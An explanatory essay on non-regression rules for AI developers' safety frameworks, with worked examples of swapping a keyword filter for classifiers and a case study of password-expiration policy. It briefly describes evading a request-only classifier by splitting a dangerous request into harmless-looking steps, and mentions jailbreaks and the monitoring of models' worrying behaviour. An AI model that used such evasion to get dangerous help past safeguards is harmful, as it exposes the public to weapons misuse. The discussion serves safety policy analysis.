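# Outcome-level and measure-level non-regression rules for AI safety commitments

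## Safety frameworks and the two kinds of no-backsliding rule

A non-regression rule for AI safety forbids an AI developer from weakening its safety commitments. A measure-level rule requires the developer to keep the particular safeguards it has promised, such as a program that blocks dangerous requests. An outcome-level rule requires the developer to maintain the protection those safeguards provide, but lets it change the safeguards themselves. The two rules treat many changes the same way, but they differ when a developer replaces one safeguard with another.

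### What developers promise

Most of the commitments discussed here appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they do about those risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), most frameworks focus on a few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

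The typical commitment is conditional. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

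The "then" in this example describes a result but not how to achieve it. A developer might achieve it by training the model to refuse, having another AI monitor requests, or removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests testing these safeguards through red teaming, in which members of a dedicated team try to elicit the dangerous behavior and approve the safeguards only if they can't.

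Real frameworks follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have security controls in place, and it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. The general standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee.

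In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response to this evidence and a separate security incident, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and tightened monitoring. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* links that finding to stronger safeguards.

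### Who can change the promises

Developers write these documents and can rewrite them. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for updates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes itself as voluntary and as a "living document". The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, but no outsider has to agree. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. The July 2026 version was the ninth in under three years. Google DeepMind also expects its framework to keep evolving (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Laws in California and the EU now affect what large developers must disclose about their frameworks,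 but the developers still draft the text.

There are good reasons to want this freedom, since the field is young and some early commitments turned out to be clumsy. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the extra days had made the tests better. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval alone doesn't show whether the commitment became weaker or better. It halves the testing on paper, but people may be safer if the slower tests catch dangers that the hurried ones missed.

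Other revisions are more substantial. The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. That may well be right, but anyone who relied on the earlier promise now has less to rely on. Other companies have drawn the same complaint. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

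One response to this is a non-regression rule, which would let developers revise their frameworks, but only in one direction. That direction is hard to define.

### The two rules stated

A safeguard, or measure, is a specific thing that a developer does to reduce risk. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of them against misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they pass, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new ways around the rest. (A classifier here is a smaller AI model that sorts text into dangerous and harmless.)

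The level of protection is how well all the safeguards together protect people against a stated harm. It is a property of the whole set, because safeguards overlap so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. How much a safeguard adds therefore depends on what the others already do, and a modest one that fills a gap may add more than a strong one that duplicates the rest.

Protection is also defined relative to a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and by what route. Calling protection "weaker" requires a baseline for comparison, which here is the set of safeguards in use just before the change.

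Write Old for that set, New for the set after the change, T for the threat model, and P(S, T) for the level of protection that a set of safeguards S gives against T. The measure-level rule is then

Old ⊆ New

In words: every safeguard in the old set is also in the new one. The developer may add to the list but may not remove anything from it. The outcome-level rule is

P(New, T) ≥ P(Old, T)

This means that protection under the new set is at least as strong as under the old set, given the same threat model T. If T differs between the two sides, the comparison is meaningless.

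If adding a safeguard never lowers protection, the measure-level rule is stricter, because any change that passes it also passes the outcome-level rule. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail. For example, a crude alarm that goes off all day can overwhelm staff who would otherwise have noticed a real attack. Apart from such cases, the two rules differ over changes that remove a safeguard.

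The two rules also require different information. To apply the measure-level rule, someone needs the old list of measures and a way to check that each is still running, so the rule is hard to apply to a framework that promises only a result. The outcome-level rule instead requires two estimates of P, one of them for a set of safeguards that may never have faced a real attacker. Frameworks can mix the two approaches. Anthropic's current policy, for example, names a package of protections against weapons misuse but allows the specifics to change if the replacements are "equally or more robust".

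Neither rule requires the old protection to have been adequate, so a developer with poor safeguards can comply with both forever by changing nothing. The if-then commitment itself determines how much protection is enough.

### A filter and a classifier

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The threat model is a single person with a basic science education who asks the chatbot for instructions. The developer publishes a list of three safeguards. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, it suspends accounts that keep making them, and it runs a keyword filter that blocks any message containing one of a few hundred words, such as the names of pathogens.

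Testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions, and 300 succeed. With the filter switched off, 310 succeed. The filter stops only ten of the 1,000 attempts because anyone can get past it by misspelling a word or describing the organism without naming it. It also blocks nursing students who ask ordinary questions about infections.

The developer wants to replace the filter with a trained classifier that reads both the request and the chatbot's answer and judges them by their meaning. With this replacement, 20 attempts succeed. If protection, P, is the share of attempts that fail, and real attackers do no better than the testers, P rises from 0.70 to 0.98.

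The outcome-level rule correctly permits the change. The measure-level rule forbids it, because the filter is in Old and not in New. Under the measure-level rule, the developer could add the classifier, which is the better safeguard, but could never remove the filter. The filter would keep blocking the nursing students, and someone would have to keep maintaining its word list.

A year later, the classifier is on the published list and part of the baseline, but it uses a lot of computing power. This is realistic, since OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring its own models used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The developer proposes replacing the classifier with one that needs less computing power because it reads only the requests, one at a time, and not the answers. When the developer repeats the test with the same 1,000 attempts,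 20 succeed again. The developer then makes an equivalence claim, an assertion that the changed set of safeguards protects at least as well as the old one.

The claim is false because the testers put each dangerous request in a single message. Real attackers also split a request into harmless-looking steps, a method that Bengio and colleagues list among the known ways around present safeguards. The old classifier caught this because the answers revealed the danger, but the cheap one does not. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 real attempts now succeed, up from 20, so that true protection has dropped from 0.98 to 0.85.

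This time the measure-level rule gives the right result. It forbids the change because the old classifier is no longer on the list, which anyone can see without running a test. The outcome-level rule as written would also forbid the change, since 0.85 is less than 0.98. But nobody knows the 0.85 figure. The people applying the rule have only a test that gave 0.98 both times, so they allow the change.

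| Change | True protection | Measure-level rule | Outcome-level rule, going by the tests | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter to classifier | 0.70 to 0.98 | Forbids | Permits | Permit |
| Classifier to cheaper classifier | 0.98 to 0.85 | Forbids | Permits | Forbid |

Each rule produces the same answer in both cases, although the right answers differ. The measure-level rule depends only on the list, and in both cases one item was removed and another added. In practice, the outcome-level rule depends on measured protection, which did not fall in either case. The cases differ in their true level of protection, which the measure-level rule leaves out and the outcome-level rule can only estimate.

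Better testing would have prevented the outcome-level rule's mistake, because testers who tried splitting their requests would have found the loss. It would not have changed the measure-level rule's answer, which doesn't depend on test results. But the measure-level rule's mistake in the first case costs some money and annoys some students, while the outcome-level rule's mistake in the second leaves people more exposed to a biological attack and leaves everyone believing that they are not. How much weight this difference deserves depends on how good the tests are, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited.

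The measure-level rule's success in the second case also depends on the wording of the published list. If the list includes only "a classifier that screens for weapons requests", the cheap classifier fits the description and the rule permits the swap. To prevent this, the list would have to specify that the classifier reads answers as well as requests, or name the exact version. But a rule that held a developer to an exact version would forbid the updates that keep the safeguard useful. Anthropic, for example, planned to update its classifiers regularly as people found new ways around them.

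Any non-regression rule raises three questions: what it keeps in place that should be removed, which improvements it allows, and what a developer can weaken under it without anyone noticing.

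## How locking in specific measures preserves ineffective safeguards

The keyword filter in the example stopped ten attempts in a thousand, and a measure-level rule would have required the developer to keep it running forever. In that case, the developer knew how little the filter did because it had tested it. Under a measure-level rule, developers have little reason to run such tests, so a useless safeguard can stay on the list for years without anyone noticing.

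### Why nobody checks

A developer usually has to choose its first safeguards before there is much evidence about what works, because waiting for good data on a new danger can be worse than acting on a reasonable guess. The developer then publishes these guesses in its list of safeguards.

From then on, if the developer drops a safeguard that worked, it breaks its commitment, and anyone who compares the two lists can see that. Keeping a safeguard that does nothing is also a mistake, but it can never be a breach, because Old ⊆ New holds whenever nothing is removed from the list.

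This removes most of the reason to test, since a test is worth paying for only if the result could change what someone does. Suppose the filter costs $500,000 a year to run, a proper test costs $50,000, and staff think there is an even chance the filter is useless. A developer free to drop the filter can expect the test to save it $250,000 in the first year. Under a measure-level rule, the filter stays whatever the result, so the developer would spend $50,000 to learn something it can't act on. It would also risk creating a document that shows one of its published safeguards doesn't work.

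This argument has a gap, because the rule allows additions. A bad test result could still lead the developer to add a better safeguard, and a developer worried about the harm might test for that reason. But it would then have to maintain both safeguards indefinitely.

The people who run the safeguard may suspect that it does little. They have other work, so they do only what the wording requires. The filter keeps running, but nobody updates its word list. Each year's list of safeguards also includes everything on last year's. If the safety budget is fixed, the old safeguards use money and staff time that could have gone to new ones, so a useless safeguard can lower protection even if it does no harm itself.

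The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized the phrase "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. By analogy, safety theater means safeguards that are visible and burdensome but reduce risk little or not at all. A safeguard can become theater without anyone intending it, if it works when people adopt it but the threat later changes. Something close to this happened with passwords.

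### Forced password changes

For decades, many organizations made people change their passwords every few months, whether or not anyone had stolen them. This made sense when computers were so slow that cracking a password could take months, because a monthly change would replace the password before an attacker could crack it. A change could also shut out an intruder who had obtained a password unnoticed. Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, describe such rules as products of past security concerns and question how well they protect accounts against real attacks.

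Mandatory password changes go back at least to a 1985 US Department of Defense guideline. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reported the first large-scale test of whether they worked. The researchers were at the University of North Carolina, which required staff, students and hospital employees to change their passwords every three months. The university gave them 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, with at least four successive passwords for each account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that can't be read directly, but an attacker can scramble a guess in the same way and see whether it matches. Using mostly standard cracking tools, the researchers recovered about 31,000 of the passwords. In 7,752 accounts, these included at least one password that the user had later replaced.

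They then simulated an attacker who has an old password and wants a later one. Their program made up to three small edits in a row to the old password, such as changing a 1 to a 2, doubling an exclamation mark, or moving the digits to the front. With 534 edits to choose from, there are about 150 million sequences, so the order in which the program tries them matters a great deal. Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, but choosing the sequence that unlocks the most remaining accounts at each step is a simple approximation that works well. The researchers worked out the order on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that the test accounts had no influence on the order.

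The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each one it broke. This assumes an attacker who can test guesses freely, for example against a stolen file. Many login pages lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but a shorter list of edits still broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. People who had made this kind of edit before were likely to do it again, and among them the three-edit search succeeded 63% of the time.

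Accounts with stronger passwords were not consistently safer. When the researchers sorted the accounts by estimated password strength, the weakest fifth did worst, with 54% broken, but the attack broke 40% of the strongest fifth and only 22% of the second-weakest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have put effort into one good password may be unwilling to invent another, though they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, stricter rules about password strength make forced changes less useful, and a list that treats the two as separate items omits this effect.

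Forced changes still give some protection, though they burden every user every three months. This attack failed in the other 59% of accounts, where a change of password might have shut an intruder out. The sample also leans toward weak passwords, because the researchers had to crack one in each account before they could start. But their set of edits was far from complete, so a determined attacker could do better. A forced change also helps only against an intruder who means to stay, since someone who wants to do all the damage at once has up to three months to do it. The researchers had no comparable system without forced changes, so they couldn't measure whether the policy also led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place, as others had reported.

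People also met the requirement without serving its purpose. In an earlier survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, half of the respondents linked their passwords through a common element, and some just increased a number at the end, as in name1, name2, name3. Another user's system blocked a fixed number of his old passwords, so he changed his password repeatedly until his favorite dropped off the list, then went back to it.

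### How long the requirement lasted

Zhang and colleagues proposed ending forced changes, perhaps in exchange for much longer passwords. Organizations were slow to adopt this. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, the chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when she arrived at the agency she received six government passwords that she had to change every 60 days. The agency was also telling employees to encourage friends and family to change their passwords often. When Cranor objected, officials wanted proof, and Digital Trends (2016) reports that the 2010 research was part of her answer. Their request was reasonable, but the practice had been standard for 25 years before anyone published comparable proof for or against it.

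The official advice changed in June 2017, when NIST, the US agency that sets technical standards, issued guidelines saying that systems "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes. Systems must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and often change the old one in a predictable way, which gives "a false sense of security". Schneier (2017), in *Changes in Password Best Practices*, welcomed the advice and called forced changes "an old idea for an old way we used computers". EDUCAUSE Review's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) described 90-day changes as an illusion of stronger security that brought needless pain and cost. Microsoft moved away from the practice in 2019, according to Sullivan (2019).

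Many organizations couldn't simply drop forced password changes, because other rules still required them. One such rule was in PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Version 3.2.1 required password changes at least every 90 days, according to Cloudaware, a cloud-management vendor. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advised companies in this position to consider compensating controls and to document why they had dropped forced changes. A company that wanted to follow the newer evidence therefore had to justify its decision to its auditor, which it could avoid by keeping the forced changes.

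In October 2024, 14 years after the North Carolina study and seven after NIST's reversal, a European Union regulation on network security still required the companies it covers to change login credentials "at predefined intervals". It also requires them to use state-of-the-art authentication methods where feasible, and it is hard to see how a company that accepts NIST's view can do both in good conscience. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still believed it recommended periodic changes, and asked for plainer wording. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice against periodic changes into a prohibition, stating that systems "SHALL NOT" require them.

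No formal non-regression rule covered passwords during these years. Habit and compliance lists were enough to keep the measure in place. A strict measure-level rule would have been worse, because it would also have bound the people who write the lists, making NIST's revision a violation.

### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

There is less evidence of the same problem at AI developers, and the most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who has a stake in the matter. He wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and soon began pushing for the rewrite of its policy that appeared in February 2026. He published his reasons the day it was released, speaking for himself rather than the company.

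Karnofsky credits the old policy with one real success. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests became hard to get around, and he believes this happened largely because the policy demanded it. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he doubts the company would have achieved it without the commitment.

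Karnofsky's view of the security work is more mixed. The policy set a standard for protecting model weights, and in practice the company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are such large files that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and someone might notice. Karnofsky thinks the controls were a pretty good bet, but he worries that they may have displaced many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks, not just weight theft.

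The controls probably do reduce risk, so it would be a mistake to call this safety theater. The case illustrates a narrower point, that a few prominent measures can take up the attention a broader effort needs. It is also one insider's impression, without figures for what Anthropic spent or details of which weaknesses it left open. Still, the policy had asked for a standard of security and Anthropic turned that into a short list of projects, which suggests that a commitment to an outcome can become a commitment to specific measures without anyone rewriting it.

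Karnofsky also warns more generally about "goodharting", named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that an indicator stops being reliable once people aim at it. Karnofsky argues that when the staff who implement a safeguard find it unreasonable, they may put their effort into meeting its wording rather than its purpose, as did the man who cycled through passwords to get back to his favorite. He adds that burdensome requirements with modest benefits can turn people against safety work as a whole.

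Another complaint concerns the policy's requirements for more capable models, which people at Anthropic generally understood to mean protecting the weights even against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance such models would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had reached this capability level would therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

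This supports the opposite conclusion from the complaint about egress controls, though people often confuse the two. Nobody had fixed a list of measures against state attackers. The required level of protection was out of reach, and letting developers swap measures would not have changed that. An outcome-level rule could have the same weakness, since it depends on an assessment by people who know the consequences of a bad result. A measure-level rule is less exposed to this because compliance depends on whether the listed controls are running. So Karnofsky's experience with security supports letting developers replace their measures, while his experience with risk assessment is a reason to be wary of letting them judge the outcome. His remedy was to set ambitious but achievable goals in a public roadmap that the company can revise.

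Much of the criticism that followed was about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, not about particular safeguards. One critic said that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the if-then structure. This critic therefore accepted changes to the measures as long as the commitment behind them stayed firm.

Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign. Others objected that a promise is worth little if a company can rewrite it whenever its leaders stop agreeing with it. One said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. Karnofsky answered that the rewrite had taken a year of hard work, which hardly seemed like changing the rules at will. This is a fair point about how the company behaved, but the obstacles to the rewrite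 were internal, and a company can remove those too. Outsiders also mostly lack the information they would need to judge a revision on its merits.

### What speaks for keeping listed measures

This shortage of information is the best argument for a measure-level rule. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether egress controls are switched on, but finding out how much they reduce the risk of theft would take a theory of who the thieves are and extensive testing. Similarly, anyone could read the policy of the university in the password study and confirm that it forced password changes. To learn what the changes achieved against a single kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues needed the password histories of thousands of people and months of work on two powerful computers.

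Fixed measures also protect against motivated reasoning. A company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard will find arguments for doing so, and its staff may sincerely believe them. Karnofsky accepts that this worry is fair, though he thinks people underrate the danger of being stuck with bad commitments. Some of the strongest evidence for the worry is his own account of people who care about safety feeling pressure to reach a convenient conclusion about what a model can do. They will surely feel the same pressure when deciding whether an expensive safeguard is still worth having.

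A safeguard may also protect against something nobody has understood yet. Egress controls, for example, slow a thief down regardless of how the thief got in. Even forced password changes are more defensible than their critics tend to allow. The current card standard, in the copy published by the compliance site WithPCI, says their purpose is to make sure that an undetected stolen password "cannot be used indefinitely". NIST's alternative is to change a password when there is evidence of theft, which doesn't help if there is no evidence. So an organization that dropped forced changes and did nothing else would lose some protection. Other safeguards make it safe to drop them, above all multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough.

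These arguments justify making safeguards hard to remove and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove them. They are strongest when a safeguard is easy to keep and hard to test. They don't justify keeping a safeguard after someone has measured it, found it weak and replaced it with something better. Cranor met the burden of proof in 2016, but under a strict measure-level rule, no evidence would have been enough to remove the safeguard.

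### Safeguards that shrink while their names stay

A developer can keep a safeguard but lose some of the protection it gave, contrary to what the defense of measure-level rules assumes. The card standard still contains the 90-day password change, but the requirement now covers much less. According to PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, the 90-day change no longer applies where a company uses multi-factor authentication. Where passwords are the only check, the company may instead analyze the security of its accounts continuously and adjust access in real time. Someone who compared the two versions by their headings would find the 90-day change in both and miss the narrowing. This narrowing was sensible because the alternatives protect accounts better, but the same comparison would also miss a harmful one.

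Exemptions can shrink an AI classifier's coverage in this way. Karnofsky mentions many decisions at Anthropic about whether to exempt customers from its classifiers or change how the classifiers work. Some exemptions are justified, since a classifier that blocks weapons requests will also block some legitimate research. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 dangerous attempts succeeded with the developer's trained classifier, compared with 310 without it. Suppose the developer exempts customers whose accounts carry a quarter of those attempts. Of the 750 attempts the classifier still screens, 15 succeed. Of the 250 it doesn't, about 78 do. The total rises from 20 to about 93, and protection falls from 0.98 to 0.91. If attackers learn which accounts are exempt and manage to use them, protection could fall as far as 0.69. The developer would still comply with the measure-level rule, because the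 classifier stays on the list throughout.

Other safeguards also have settings that a developer can loosen while nominally keeping the safeguard. A developer could raise the limit on outgoing data tenfold and still have egress bandwidth controls. The European regulation requires credential changes at predefined intervals but sets no maximum, so on a literal reading an interval of ten years would comply. The people who run a safeguard may also disagree about what its name covers. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues thought Anthropic's security standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, and others disagreed. He thinks meeting the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably met the looser one even without egress controls.

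A more detailed list could state who is exempt, where the limits are set and which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop. But like a list that names an exact version of a classifier, it would also lock in the details that turn out to be wrong. Karnofsky describes a looser check. Anthropic had published a report explaining how its safeguards met the standard, and when staff considered an exemption or a change to the classifiers, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that added risk, though it didn't rule any of them out. The check depends on the company continuing to publish the report and on outside readers knowing enough to question the explanation.

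## What a "level of protection" is and how it can be stated

An outcome-level rule would catch the weakening of a safeguard that remains on the list, but only if people can say how much protection there was before. The filter example measured protection as the share of dangerous attempts that fail. This measure is easy to use, but it leaves out how many people try and what happens when someone succeeds. Developers can also state the level as an estimated risk, as a type of attacker the safeguards should stop, or as a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same change can lower protection by one of these standards but not by another.

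### Four ways to state it

| How the level is stated | What people can observe | What they must judge | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of a harm | Detected attempts, bypasses in tests | The chance that a bypass leads to harm | Rarely, and only after the harm |
| Performance on a test | The score | Whether real attacks resemble the test | The score drops below a threshold |
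| Class of attacker | Controls in place, results of practice attacks | Who is in the class and what they can do | Such an attacker succeeds and someone notices |
| Safety case | The evidence for each step | Whether the steps add up, and how much risk is acceptable | A step turns out to be false |

The most direct way is to estimate the harm itself. For misuse of a chatbot, the estimate has three factors:

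expected harmful events = attempts × chance of bypass × chance of harm per bypass

Suppose people try to get past the safeguards 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and 0.1% of these bypasses lead to an attack. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years on average.

The developer can count the attempts it detects and estimate the bypass rate from tests. The last factor is mostly a matter of judgment, because it depends on what happens after the chatbot answers, such as whether the person can get the materials and do the lab work. There are no records for a kind of attack that has never happened. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it accepts that safeguards may have to prevent harms that have never occurred. A breach of a risk level like this would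 hardly ever be noticeable. At 0.05 events a year, the chance of a year without an attack is about 95%. If the risk doubles, the chance is still about 90%, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that the level has held.

Test results are much easier to check. OpenAI's framework calls for a measure and a threshold for each safeguard. OpenAI suggests measures such as how much effort a red team needs to succeed and how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones also sets a level of this kind. Some targets concern speed. In August 2026 OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying behavior by one of its own models. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes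 should pause the activity. Anyone with the logs can check whether the company met these targets, but not how much damage a model could do in the meantime.

A high test score is weak evidence of protection if the test is too easy. Under its first framework, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning its dangerous-capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on. The 2025 version calls this approach "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of that version, explains that safeguards usually work against someone who simply asks the question, but a determined user will try a jailbreak. The old test could therefore give a high score to safeguards that would stop only the least serious attackers.

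Naming the attacker deals with part of this problem. RAND, a US research organization, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop. They run from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, develop a new biological or chemical weapon.

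A developer can hire experts to imitate such a team and try to get in. Someone still has to judge whether the experts are as good as the real attackers, and which attackers are plausible. Anthropic would set the standard by the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so a new international agreement could lower the required level even if the technology in the threat model stayed the same. A detected theft by someone in the class would show that the level had failed. The scale is also coarse, so a developer could lose a good deal of protection and still be at SL4. A non-regression rule that used only these levels would not detect that loss.

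A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. A safety case for the chatbot might be that the model refuses most dangerous requests, a classifier catches most of the rest, and the company bans persistent attackers before they learn enough to do harm. Reviewers can examine the evidence for each step, but they must also judge whether the steps leave gaps and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. That definition is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

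The advantage of a safety case is that people can find its flaws before anyone gets hurt. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak that defeats the classifier, the second step is false and the argument needs repair. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training if a new problem might invalidate the case. But finding a false step doesn't show how much protection is gone, since the other safeguards may make up for most of it. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation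 or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

### Why the same safeguards can protect less

Suppose the developer in the risk example releases a more capable model without changing its safeguards. The new model gives better instructions, so a bypass is twice as likely to end in an attack, 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The expected harm doubles, to 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.10 events a year. To keep expected harm at 0.05, the developer must cut the bypass rate from 5% to 2.5%. If the better model also attracts twice as many attempts, the rate must fall to 1.25%. In general, when attempts grow by a factor a and the chance of harm per bypass grows by a factor h, the bypass rate must fall to 1/(a × h) of what it was.

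A measure-level rule would not detect the increase in risk, because the old and new lists are identical. An outcome-level rule that used the share of attempts that fail would not detect it either, because that share is 0.95 with both models. An outcome-level rule would detect the increase only if P covered the chance of harm after a bypass and the rule compared the new safeguards on the new model with the old safeguards on the old model.

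A developer in this position has kept every safeguard it promised, but people now have less protection, so it is debatable whether the developer has weakened anything. If an outcome-level rule applies here, it is far more demanding than it looks, because each more capable model needs better safeguards to keep risk at the same level. It would also hold developers responsible for things they only partly control, such as the number of attackers.

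OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. It extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, whereas its rule for other advanced models covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra and kept many jobs on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work themselves, so that safeguards can improve along with the models they guard. That may happen, but the level of protection will hold only if safeguards improve at least as fast as the danger grows.

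Anthropic's policy leaves more room for the level of protection to fall. For models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it uses against known weapons, and it would apply them to more uses of the model. In its recommendation to the industry, Anthropic says such models will probably need similar measures held to a higher standard, but its own plan doesn't require that standard. If Anthropic did only the minimum, the bypass rate on the covered uses could stay the same while the harm from each bypass grew.

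### One total or many hazards

The calculation so far covers a single harm, but most systems can cause several, and a change may reduce one while increasing another. Suppose new safeguards cut hazard A from 10 expected events a year to 4 but raise hazard B from 2 to 7. The total falls from 12 to 11. A rule against increasing the total would permit this change even though B more than triples, while a rule against increasing any individual hazard would forbid it.

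Adding the two counts also means treating an A event and a B event as equally bad. If each B event counts as much as w events of type A, the total goes from 10 + 2w to 4 + 7w, which is an increase whenever w is more than 1.2. The change therefore does more harm than good if a B event is even a quarter worse than an A event. Someone has to choose w, and a developer that wants to make the change has a reason to choose a low one. The two hazards may also fall on different people, in which case those exposed to B face more risk even if the total improves.

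Judging each hazard separately avoids the need for weights, and the US Clean Air Act does something similar by testing pollutants one at a time. But it is hard to decide what counts as a separate hazard. The keyword filter blocked every message that contained a listed word. If the classifier that replaced it lets through even one dangerous request naming a listed pathogen, the hazard "requests that name a listed pathogen" has increased, even though far fewer attempts succeed overall. With categories this narrow, a hazard-by-hazard rule would work almost like a measure-level rule, because every old safeguard would protect against some hazard better than its replacement.

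AI frameworks use broader categories. OpenAI considers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement separately, and asks whether its safeguards in each category address every plausible known route to severe harm. Anthropic assesses the remaining risk from each threat and then the overall risk. It also has something close to an outcome-level rule. After publishing a report on its safeguards, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it described or report noteworthy departures from them, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the level of risk. The policy doesn't specify whether this means the overall risk or the risk from each threat, which would determine whether the change in the example with A and B was allowed.

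### The French rail rule

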